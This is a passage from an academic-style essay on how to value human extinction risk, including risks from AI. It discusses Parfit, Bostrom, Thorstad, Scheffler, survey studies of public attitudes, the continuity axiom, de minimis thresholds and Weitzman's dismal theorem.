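Jones conceded that many people would be more cautious about extinction. Economists call this catastrophe aversion, which means preferring deaths that are spread out to a risk of them all happening at once, even when the expected number is the same.

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that catastrophe aversion can conflict with fairness. Suppose one person is certain to die and another is safe. It seems fairer to give each of them an independent 50% chance of death. The expected number of deaths is still one, but now there is a 25% chance that neither dies, a 50% chance that one does, and a 25% chance that both do. Anyone who prefers this arrangement, and who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, must also prefer a coin toss between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death, whereas a catastrophe-averse person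 would prefer the one certain death.

Keeney's argument treats the two deals in the footnote 21 objection alike if a lottery picks the victims, because everyone then faces a 97% risk of death either way. A method that the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 distinguishes them. For each possible outcome, it finds the equal share per person that would be as good as the actual distribution, then averages these shares, weighted by their probabilities. One way to find the equal share is to average the square roots of people's years and square the result. If 3% of people get 1,400 years and the rest get none, the equal share is (0.03 × 37.4)², or about 1.3 years, far below the 40 that people have now. In the gamble, either everyone gets 1,400 years or everyone gets none, so neither outcome is unequal and the average is still 42 years.

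Bostrom's reply about fairness is therefore consistent. A standard method from welfare economics can justify refusing the certain killing and accepting the gamble. But the method ranks the gamble higher only because extinction leaves no survivors who are better off than the dead, which is a strange thing to count in favour of extinction.

In 2017, Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed studies of people's attitudes to large accidents and similar risks, and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. These studies do not settle the matter, because an accident that kills hundreds of people still leaves nearly everyone else alive, while extinction leaves no one. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference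 seems to be that others will outlive them. Bostrom's formula has no term for whether anyone is left, so it gives the two deals the same score.

### How much people care about what comes after them

Such a term could come from the preferences of people alive today, who may want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and not only from the interests of future generations. Häggström argues that most people's preferences extend well beyond their own lifespan and wellbeing. He makes the believable guess that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse would be worth taking for the chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

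Bostrom does discuss people's concern for others. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so Bostrom expects the two to roughly cancel out. Häggström observes that this covers only concern for people already alive. When a commenter raised the wish that the world should not end, Bostrom answered that it belonged in the postponed analysis of existential risk. But people alive now have this wish, so it belongs in this calculation too if a person-affecting view counts what existing people want, and not only how long and how well they live.

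Suppose each person values humanity's survival as highly as V extra years of their own life. The cutoff then becomes 1 − (40 + V)/(1,400 + V). If V is 40, so that people value humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own lives, the cutoff only falls from 97% to 94%. Lowering it to 10% would take a V of about 12,200 years. If the launch adds only 20 years of life, a V of 40 lowers the cutoff more, from 33% to 20%.

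A modest concern for humanity can still make a large difference to timing. In the earlier example, launching at a 32% risk gives people a life expectancy of 774 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the extinction risk at launch would fall to 16%.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that almost every measure suggests people's concern for humanity's future is not strong. People are having fewer children, political debate is nearly all about the living, and decades of worry about the climate have not overcome the appeal of cheap fossil fuels. Barnett accepts that most people have some concern, but says it would have to be very strong to override their interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease or keeping their parents alive.

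Another commenter replied that governments do plan for people not yet born, for instance by requiring nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on such things than on the comfort of current citizens.

Low spending is weak evidence about what people value, though. One couple having a child, or one driver buying less petrol, has almost no effect on whether humanity survives. A person could care a great deal about humanity's survival and still do neither, just as people who want clean air may keep driving. Researchers can ask people about the preference directly in experiments. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a smaller humanity that lasts longer, such as one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. This suggests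 that people value humanity's continuation for its own sake, as well as for the happy lives it would contain, but it does not show how many years of their own lives they would give up for it.

Barnett's test can also be applied to the benefit. As another commenter noted, societies give extreme longevity almost no priority, and many people dislike the idea. If behaviour is a good guide to what people value, they care much less about living for 1,400 years than Bostrom's formula assumes, and only a lower risk is worth taking for it.

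## Parfit's two catastrophes: whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves

A catastrophe that kills nearly everyone leaves some people to carry on, and Bostrom's formula values these survivors only for their own years of life. The best-known argument that they matter far more is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit believed that the gap between the 99% war and extinction is "very much greater" than the gap between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the second gap is larger.

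If only deaths count, most people are right that going from peace to a war that kills 99% of people is worse than going from that war to extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 7.92 billion and the second kills the remaining 80 million, so the first is 99 times as bad. Parfit replies that the 80 million could rebuild. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's possible history were a day, the part so far would fill a fraction of a second.

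This assumes that the survivors recover. If they died out a century later, the two wars would have nearly the same result.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians judge outcomes by total happiness, and extinction would remove almost all the happiness there could ever be. The other group cares much more about science, art and progress towards a just world than about total happiness, and expects the greatest achievements to come in future centuries.

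### Counting the lives that would follow

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates how counting future generations changes the expected toll of a small extinction risk. If a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll is 8 billion × 0.000001 = 8,000. Bostrom has estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, assuming a billion people at a time, each living for a century, over a billion years. Replacing 8 billion with 10¹⁶ raises the expected toll to 10 billion, more than the number of people now alive. Häggström calls this a death toll, but nearly all of these people would never be born, and many philosophers deny that never being born is the same kind of loss as dying.

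At the US value of a statistical life of $10 million, removing the risk is worth $80 billion, or $10 per person, if only people alive today count. If future people count equally, it is worth $100 quadrillion, which is close to a thousand years of world output. Nobody could pay that, but the price is still finite. A planner who discounts later years, as Jones's planner does, would set a much lower price.

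How much counting future people lowers the risk cutoff depends on who gets the benefit. Suppose, as in the earlier offer, that doubling income raises the value of a life from 100 to 110, and add 10¹⁶ future people to the 8 billion alive. If only people now alive get the higher income, the highest extinction risk worth accepting falls from 9% to about 1 in 12.5 million. If every later generation gets it too, the cutoff returns to 9%, because the gains have grown in the same proportion as the losses. If a slower and safer path leads to the same AI technology, later generations will have it either way. Developing it faster then helps only the people who live in the meantime, so a cutoff near the lower figure applies, even though advocates of fast development might argue that AI will benefit everyone who ever lives.

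Counting future lives can even favour risking extinction. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) cites estimates that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people living in computer simulations. Suppose humanity could reach that future only by building a dangerous AI, and would otherwise have 10¹⁶ descendants on Earth. Someone who only adds up lives should then accept almost any risk of extinction.

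Adding up lives also leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which he could not accept. It implies that ten billion people with excellent lives would be a worse outcome than a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living. Judging by average happiness avoids this but leads to something worse. In one of Parfit's examples, a disease sterilises every nation except France, where people are best off. The average rises because the other nations die out, so by this standard their disappearance is an improvement, even though it makes the French slightly worse off. Parfit hoped that someone would find a principle without such results, which he called Theory X, and admitted that he had not found it. He was therefore more confident that extinction would be terrible than he was in any theory that would explain why.

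The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts the Repugnant Conclusion in order to explain why extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. His *Who Cares?* (2021) rejects several arguments that extinction would not matter, including some from pessimists such as Schopenhauer and David Benatar, who think that life contains more bad than good. If they are right, future lives have negative value, and counting them reduces the amount worth paying to prevent extinction. Tännsjö thinks that happy life should continue indefinitely and that this is worth great sacrifices, including a period of global despotism to stop climate change. He writes that "any monetary price seems to be worth paying" to avert an extinction that may otherwise be certain. But people who would give up everything they own to prevent certain extinction can still choose to pay only a modest amount to remove a one-in-a-million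 chance of it.

### How long humanity would otherwise last

Häggström's figure of 10 billion takes for granted that a humanity which survives this one risk will last a billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward*, using a model in which each century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

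v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk of extinction is 20% per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%. The table shows this calculation for the one-in-a-million example, assuming a billion lives per century, as in Bostrom's estimate.

| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected further centuries | Expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk |
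|---|---|---|
| Future people not counted | – | 8,000 lives |
| 20% | 4 | 12,000 lives |
| 0.1% | 999 | about 1 million lives |
| 1 in 10 million | about 10 million | about 10 billion lives |

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, counting future generations raises the price put on extinction risk by half. The price rises more than a millionfold only if the risk in later centuries is extremely low.

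Many people who think extinction is the most important problem also think it is quite likely, and Thorstad argues that these beliefs are in tension. Suppose each century carries an extinction risk r and is worth v, and we could remove a fraction f of this century's risk without changing later risks. This would save humanity with probability f × r, and the future it saves is worth v/r, counting this century. Multiplying the two gives f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth one century of human life, whether that risk is 20% or 0.1%.

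Thorstad tries several assumptions that might support the larger figures, with the risk set at 20% per century. If each century is better than the last by the same amount, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as the present century. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, the same reduction is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, which is far more than anyone knows how to do, is worth five-ninths as much as the present century.

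The argument's weakest assumption is that the danger stays constant. Many people who worry about extinction believe that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", after which the risk will be much lower. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Humanity then has a 64% chance of surviving the first two centuries, and its expected future is 641 centuries, compared with four if the risk stays at 20%. Thorstad thinks there is little evidence for such a drop. Someone who expects a single dangerous transition to advanced AI has more reason to predict one than someone who worries about nuclear weapons, which will still exist next century. But for the future to contain 10¹⁶ lives, the later risk must fall to about 1 in 10 million per century, and nobody has evidence that it will.

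Häggström has come to regard future generations as "an impractical detour" when arguing about AI, because AI may kill people who are alive now. He also doubts whether anyone should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers and act on the result. He judges the present risk unacceptable without relying on future generations or tiny probabilities, since he puts it well into double-digit percentages.

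### Work that needs successors

Parfit's other group can explain why extinction would be worse than the deaths it involves without appealing to 10¹⁶ future lives. Much of what people do makes sense only if others come after them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. In *The Afterlife* (Scheffler 2012), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. Only the people still alive on the last day die early, yet most readers find the scenario appalling.

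According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, people react this way without "doing the sums" to estimate how much happiness the future would have contained. Scheffler concludes that valuing something includes wanting it to last. He also thinks that if people knew no one would live after them, they would stop caring about much of what they now do. Blumenthal-Barby, in *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, gives research in science, technology and medicine as examples. Someone looking for a cancer treatment that is decades away would have little reason to continue.

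In a passage printed in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler goes further, saying that in "a very specific sense" our own survival matters less to us than the survival of humanity. He means that losing humanity would do more to undermine our ability to care about anything else than our own deaths would. Anyone adding this concern to Bostrom's formula would need to know how many years of life a person would give up for humanity's survival, but Scheffler is not making a claim about that here.

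Scheffler's argument also fits a slow or predictable extinction better than a sudden one. The people in his story live knowing that nobody will follow them, but nobody would have to live that way if an AI killed everyone in an afternoon. The victims' work would still come to nothing, but that is bad for them only if events after a person's death can harm that person, which philosophers have argued about since antiquity. Some things, such as friendship, music and looking after each other, would still be worthwhile even for people who knew they were the last.

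It is also unclear how many successors people need. Humanity will end eventually whatever we do, and few people lose interest in their work because of that. A few hundred years of successors might be enough for most projects. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending it at some point, which could leave those generations with a tragic choice. On this account, extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, but how much worse depends on what the people alive at the time care about rather than on the number of future lives lost.

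### Humanity as a thing worth keeping

In "On the Survival of Humanity", the philosopher Johann Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value: it is valuable for its own sake, as a wonder of nature or a great work of art may be. He thinks we have reason to preserve such things once they exist. This reason depends neither on the number of future people nor on anyone's projects. Mogensen groups Frick's view with others on which humanity is something to conserve. Frick's view explains why losing the last 80 million people would be worse than losing any other 80 million, without implying that people should have more children or that a larger humanity would be better.

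Frick leaves open what has to survive. In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that most people, when pressed, do not use the word to mean simply all living humans. They seem to have in mind something more like a corporate body, which exists independently of its members. If so, it is hard to say which disasters would destroy it. Humanity might not survive in a few thousand people who had lost all knowledge of human history, but it might survive in intelligent machines that carried on human science and art. Someone who holds this view needs to settle such cases before using it to judge a risk from AI.

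Final value is also the hardest of these grounds to turn into a price. A museum might own the only surviving painting by some master and refuse to sell it for any sum, yet still display it to visitors, which carries a small risk of theft or fire. An economist could divide the benefit to visitors by the extra risk and report an implicit price for the painting. The curators could reply that they judged only that this risk was reasonable for this purpose, not that any amount of money was as good as the painting. That view is consistent, but it gives them no rule for deciding whether ten times the risk would be reasonable too.

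A stricter version would give humanity's survival lexical priority. Parfit discusses the Catholic theologian John Henry Newman's view that no amount of pain could be as bad as the least amount of sin. He calls such views coherent, and finds them more plausible when the two things belong to quite different categories, as survival and consumption arguably do. But this version forbids even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction for the sake of consumption. Frick's comparison with art and nature doesn't support such strictness, since people who love a forest or a cathedral still limit what they spend to protect it.

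### The case for counting only the deaths

Some philosophers think all these attempts are mistaken because there is no further loss to find. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct, since nobody is left afterwards to suffer from humanity's absence. "Further-loss" views, such as Parfit's, hold that humanity's absence is also bad, either in itself or because of what it prevents.

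The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. Torres, who holds an equivalence view, sees nothing bad in it if everyone chooses freely and the last generation lives comfortably to the end.

Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. A person can reject a principle because of what it would do to them, but someone who never exists has no such complaint. Torres quotes her as saying that a principle allowing extinction "would not be rejectable" if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people alive now.

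Under this argument, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction still counts as equivalent to 8,000 deaths, the figure that Jones and Bostrom in effect use. The argument does not justify gambling with extinction, because a war or an AI that killed eight billion people against their will would be a terrible wrong to each of them.

The view is harder to accept when the living have almost nothing at stake. Suppose a drug cured hay fever but left everyone who took it infertile, and every person on Earth knowingly chose to take it. Nobody would have a complaint, so the view implies that ending humanity to cure hay fever would not be wrong. Its defenders can answer that people would bitterly regret the choice, for the reasons Scheffler gives. Most people probably would, but this answer makes the wrongness of the choice depend on their regret. If the drug also took away the regret, this objection to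 taking it would disappear, and many people would find that even more disturbing.

### What people say when asked

Parfit's prediction about most people went untested for 35 years. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people from the British and American publics and the University of Oxford's students. They changed Parfit's "peace" to "no catastrophe" and lowered the death toll in his smaller catastrophe from 99% to 80%, to make recovery easier to believe in. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

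Other participants saw one of four changed versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, if humanity survived, even after losing 80% of its members, it would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
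|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him, but a short reminder of the long-term consequences doubled the share of the public who agreed. The researchers infer that people normally think about the victims and forget what would come later. In a separate group of 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, 86% of those who gave the usual ranking agreed with Parfit without a reminder.

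The 77% figure should be read with some caution. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the results, Schubert (2018) called the utopian version "a very strong manipulation". It guaranteed recovery and a wonderful future, and included the statement that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. In an earlier part of the study, Americans on average expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

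The answers to the original question are also weaker evidence about a price than they seem. Of 8 billion people, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills 1.6 billion more. A person who judges the second loss to be worse than the first must think the lost future is as bad as more than 4.8 billion extra deaths. Someone who valued it at 4 billion deaths would give the majority's answer, even though they think extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. For that person, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would count as 12,000 deaths instead of 8,000. For someone in the minority, it would count as more than 12,800, with no upper limit.

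Newer research has examined how extinction compares with other social problems, but has not repeated Parfit's question. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, four with Americans and one with Chinese participants. Between 66% and 70% said that extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons Americans found strongest were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. These reasons come from both sides of the philosophers' dispute.

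Survey answers about the priority of preventing extinction depended on the question. When asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% for preventing it to be the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%.

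Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these judgments. Before asking about extinction, they asked some participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but had no detectable effect on how participants ranked extinction against other problems. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change the ranking either. If people's priorities respond so little to the size of the risk or the loss, we cannot infer a stable rate of exchange from them. The median American said that 11% of the world's income should go towards reducing extinction risk, compared with the 2% they believed it gets now. But the question did not specify how much risk the money would remove, so the answer does not give a price per unit of risk reduction.

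## Crossing the street: the argument that trade-offs with extinction cannot be avoided

Surveys have not found a stable rate at which people would trade extinction against other things, but people's behaviour suggests that they make such trades all the time. Häggström points out that anyone who crosses a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He puts that chance above 10⁻³⁰, or one in a million trillion trillion. In Sarajevo in 1914, for example, a wrong turn and a chance meeting led to the First World War. Yet people cross streets to buy a newspaper. Economists argue from cases like this that everyone already accepts some risk of extinction for ordinary benefits, so refusing to name a price only hides the one implied by their choices.

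### One cent and a small chance of death

Older versions of the argument concern one person's death. The best known comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1971 book *Essays in the Theory of Risk-Bearing*. Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, describes Arrow's comparison of three actions: receiving one cent, receiving nothing, and receiving one cent with a small probability of death. Under one of Arrow's axioms, anyone who prefers a cent to nothing must also prefer the cent with the risk of death to nothing, if the risk is small enough. Arrow admitted that this may sound "outrageous at first blush". If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, one cent is worth a one-in-a-billion risk of death.

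Chichilnisky thinks the outrage is justified and replaces Arrow's axiom with one that makes choices sensitive to very rare events. Under the new axiom, a person may refuse to take any risk of death, however small, to get one cent instead of half a cent. The same person may still accept a small risk of death for a billion dollars or a drug that cures cancer.

Many people feel this way, but the view has an odd consequence. Someone who would take a one-in-a-million risk of death for a billion dollars would have to refuse the same deal split into 100 billion instalments of one cent, each with a 1 in 10¹⁷ risk of death, although the total money and risk are the same.

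### From small risks to a price

Applied to extinction, the argument has five steps:

1. Every option carries some probability of extinction, including doing nothing.
2. People have to choose, and their choices rank the options.
3. If the ranking satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory, it gives extinction a finite utility.
4. A finite utility fixes how much extinction risk any given benefit is worth.
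5. Extinction risk therefore has a price, whether or not anyone states it.

The first step is hard to deny. The second fails if some options are incomparable, an objection that the US decision to stop pricing deaths from air pollution will test. Most of the dispute is about the third step, particularly the continuity axiom, which rules out an infinite price.

Take three outcomes, where A is better than B and B is better than C. The axiom holds that there is some probability p, greater than 0 and less than 1, for which

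B ~ [A, p, C].

The symbol ~ means "is exactly as good as", and the brackets describe a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. However bad C is, some gamble that risks it is acceptable, even if A is only slightly better than B.

Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of someone who has dropped a £5 note and goes back across the street for it, at some risk of being run over. Let A be life with the £5, B life without it, and C human extinction. On the scale used earlier, B has a utility of 100, and suppose that the £5 adds 0.0001. The gamble is exactly as good as B when the risk of extinction is

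1 − p = (A − B)/(A − C).

| Utility of extinction | Highest extinction risk worth accepting for £5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| −10,000 | 1 in 101 million |
| −10¹² | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| −10²⁶ | 1 in 10³⁰ |

The greater the loss assigned to extinction, the lower the acceptable risk, but no finite loss lowers it to zero. A person can therefore accept the axiom and still think extinction is almost unimaginably bad.

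### Whether anyone has to accept the axiom

Going back for the £5 does not prove that the axiom is correct. As Stefánsson notes, people may not even think of the danger, and the fact that they take such risks does not make it irrational to refuse them. Choices made without considering the danger are poor evidence of what people would endorse on reflection.

A better argument for the axiom starts from smaller differences. Many people who reject continuity for extinction accept it for what Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and unacceptable risk*, call "easy cases", where each outcome is only slightly worse than the one before. Stefánsson also assumes that a chance of something bad can always be exchanged for a smaller chance of something slightly worse. Repeating the exchange eventually replaces the original chance with a smaller chance of the worst outcome.

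Suppose a government would accept a one-in-a-million risk of one death to save £5. Each time the number of deaths doubles, it cuts the risk it will accept to a tenth, although halving it would be enough to keep the expected number of deaths constant. After 33 doublings, the toll is 8.6 billion, more than everyone alive, and the government would still accept a risk of 1 in 10³⁹ to save £5.

To stop the descent, someone has to find a step where a slightly worse outcome becomes one that nothing could justify risking. The obvious candidate is the step from a handful of survivors to none. Stefánsson grants, for the sake of argument, that extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction. But 5,000 survivors of a disaster would have some chance of recovering and some chance of dying out within a century, and 4,000 survivors would have slightly worse chances. Since outcomes just short of extinction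 already carry a risk of extinction, the last step is smaller than it looks.

### Putting survival first

A person who still rejects continuity could give survival lexical priority. They would then compare options by their probability of extinction, and consider everything else only when those probabilities are exactly equal. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, has the same structure, although he offered it as a rule of thumb. The philosophers Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches proposed a lexical rule in 2021 to make sense of the precautionary principle, the idea in environmental law that a threat of serious damage can justify action before the science is certain.

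Under this rule, any difference in extinction risk, however small, outweighs everything else. Suppose one policy would end world poverty at an extinction risk of 1 in 10 million, and another would leave everyone as poor as they are now at a risk lower by 1 in 10³⁰. The rule requires the second policy. It would also require people to give up music and football if they could spend the time watching for asteroids instead.

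Replying that every option carries some risk does not help, because the rule then requires whichever option carries the least, as Stefánsson points out in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. A defender can say, more plausibly, that nobody knows whether crossing a particular street makes extinction more or less likely, so the chances cancel and we can decide based on whether we want the newspaper. This is a good answer for streets, but the slightest evidence that one option is safer breaks the tie, and most important decisions come with some evidence.

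Bartha and DesRoches defend their rule mainly as an accurate model of how people reason when they take precautions, but they also give a practical argument for it. When nobody can estimate the probabilities and utilities well, giving priority to avoiding catastrophe may produce better decisions than a calculation with invented numbers. Stefánsson accepts that it may. As a shortcut, though, the rule works only if people ignore very small differences in risk, so they have to decide which differences are small enough to ignore.

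### Ignoring the smallest risks

The natural repair is a cutoff below which a risk doesn't count. Lawyers and risk analysts call such a risk *de minimis*, meaning too small to bother with. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who gives one value absolute priority is pushed towards a cutoff. Counting every probability of violating that value would forbid almost everything, while counting only certain violations would mean the priority almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.

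But small risks add up. Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), imagine a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose. Suppose killing an innocent person is always wrong, but a chance of innocence below 5% can be ignored. If two skiers each have a 4% chance of being innocent, each shot is permissible. Yet shooting both is forbidden, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 7.8%.

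Huemer objects that this breaks a plausible principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, it should be right to do both. The same problem arises with extinction. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million, and two new technologies each carry an independent risk of 0.9 in a million. A government could approve either one, but not both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply to Jackson and Smith by considering each possible victim separately. They argue that neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being killed while innocent, so nobody's rights are violated and both shots are permissible. Huemer notes that this reply fails when several risks fall on the same person. Risks of extinction always do, because each one endangers the same eight billion people, apart from those who are born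 or die between one risk and the next.

Häggström makes a similar point about AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. If every company accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. With a cutoff of one in a million per decision, reaching the same odds would take about 700,000 decisions.

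The cutoff could apply to the total risk instead. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that nobody could use such a rule. A regulator assessing one chemical would need to know the risks of every chemical that people will introduce later. But if each local authority looks only at its own area, all of them may ignore a risk that is almost certain to kill someone somewhere.

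A limit on total extinction risk may be less hopeless, since few activities carry a measurable risk of killing everyone. The first nuclear test and particle colliders show how such limits work. But a limit on the total still implies a price. When several projects compete for the permitted risk, someone has to decide which ones offer enough benefit for the share they use, and the least valuable project approved sets the implicit price.

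Making the cutoff vague does not help either. Stefánsson imagines God making a government a series of offers, each with a higher GDP and a slightly higher chance of extinction than the one before. Suppose each offer adds $1 trillion to GDP and one in a billion to the risk. If no single step can turn a negligible risk into an unacceptable one, the government should prefer each offer to the one before. But after 100 million offers the risk is 10%, and the government should prefer the first offer to that, so its preferences are circular. To avoid this, it must either let a one-in-a-billion increase in risk matter more than any amount of money, or hold that at some point it may choose neither of two neighbouring offers.

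A government that puts a finite price on extinction has an easier way to stop accepting such offers. Each extra trillion dollars does less good than the one before, while each extra one-in-a-billion risk does about the same harm, so at some point the next offer is no longer worth taking.

### Dividing one risk into many

Whether a risk falls below a cutoff also depends on how people describe the possible outcomes. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) gives the example of a pile of 10 million pills, one of which is poisoned while the rest cure headaches. If risks below 1 in 5 million don't count, you may give a friend a pill from the pile. If ten of the pills are poisoned, the chance of killing your friend is 1 in a million, which is above the cutoff. But if death from each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each outcome has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and you may ignore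 them all.

Extinction from AI could be divided in the same way, into engineered pandemics, nuclear war, a takeover by machines and hundreds of variations on each. A company that assessed them one at a time might find that none exceeded its cutoff. Ordinary expected utility does not have this problem, because dividing an outcome into parts does not change the sum.

Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. Drawing a poisoned pill is no more abnormal than drawing any other, so the friend's death would count however one divides it into separate outcomes. The implication for extinction is less clear. Nothing would be more abnormal than everyone dying, and if that is enough for people to ignore extinction, they could in principle ignore it even when it is quite probable.

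Lundgren and Stefánsson raise another objection in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023). Suppose two playground paints are identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer. If that chance doesn't count, the paints are equally good, even though the risky one is never better and sometimes worse. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers their criticisms and suggests changes to the theory. Letting tiny risks break ties easily meets the paint objection. The accumulation of small risks is harder to deal with, because each new technology offers some benefit, so there is no tie to break.

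### Treating extinction as infinitely bad

Treating extinction as infinitely bad, as some people would, makes it impossible in expected utility theory to prefer a small risk of extinction to a large one. Smith shows why with a doctor who has three drugs for a fatal disease. All of them cure it, but they have different chances of killing the patient, and the doctor should obviously choose the safest. If death has a utility of minus infinity, however, the theory ranks the three drugs as equally good, because minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity.

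For extinction the result is worse, because every option carries some risk of it. Crossing a street, launching an untested superintelligence and deliberately trying to kill everyone would all have the same expected utility. A person who chose infinity to express how much survival matters would therefore have no reason to protect it. The philosopher John Broome, whom Stefánsson quotes, also doubts that anything could be infinitely bad for us: "We are a finite species living on a finite planet."

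The economist Martin Weitzman found a related difficulty in 2009 while studying climate change. His "dismal theorem" is about how much people should give up today to have slightly more in a future that might be catastrophic. Worse catastrophes are less likely, but an extra dollar is worth more to the people who live through them. If the probability falls more slowly than the value of a dollar rises, the worst cases dominate the expected value of an extra dollar and make it infinite. Weitzman argued that we should expect this for the climate, because we have too little data to rule out extreme warming with enough confidence. Taken literally, the model implies that people should give up almost everything they have for a tiny improvement in the future.

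A simplified example with invented probabilities shows how this happens. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that reduces consumption to some fraction of today's level, with every fraction between 0 and 1 equally likely. Under the utility curve −1/c, a dollar is worth 1/c² times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a fraction c. The value today of a promise to deliver one extra dollar if the catastrophe happens is

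0.01 × ∫ (1/c²) dc.

The integral from 0 to 1 is infinite, so we need a lowest level of consumption, f, below which civilisation has ended and an extra dollar is useless. The promise is then worth 0.01 × (1/f − 1). The choice of f also determines how bad the end of civilisation is, because falling from today's consumption to f lowers utility by 1/f − 1 units. One unit equals a year of today's consumption, valued at what an extra dollar is worth today.

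| Floor, as a fraction of today's consumption | Loss from each year without civilisation, in years of consumption | Value today of the promised dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | 6 | $0.06 |
| 1/100 | 99 | $0.99 |
| 1/10,000 | 9,999 | $99.99 |
| None | Infinite | Infinite |

The first row uses Jones's figure of 6 for the value of a year of life. Weitzman likewise made the sum finite with a parameter that resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation as a whole. The amount worth giving up grows without limit as that parameter does. His model therefore gives no usable answer until someone puts a finite value on civilisation, and the answer then depends mostly on that value.

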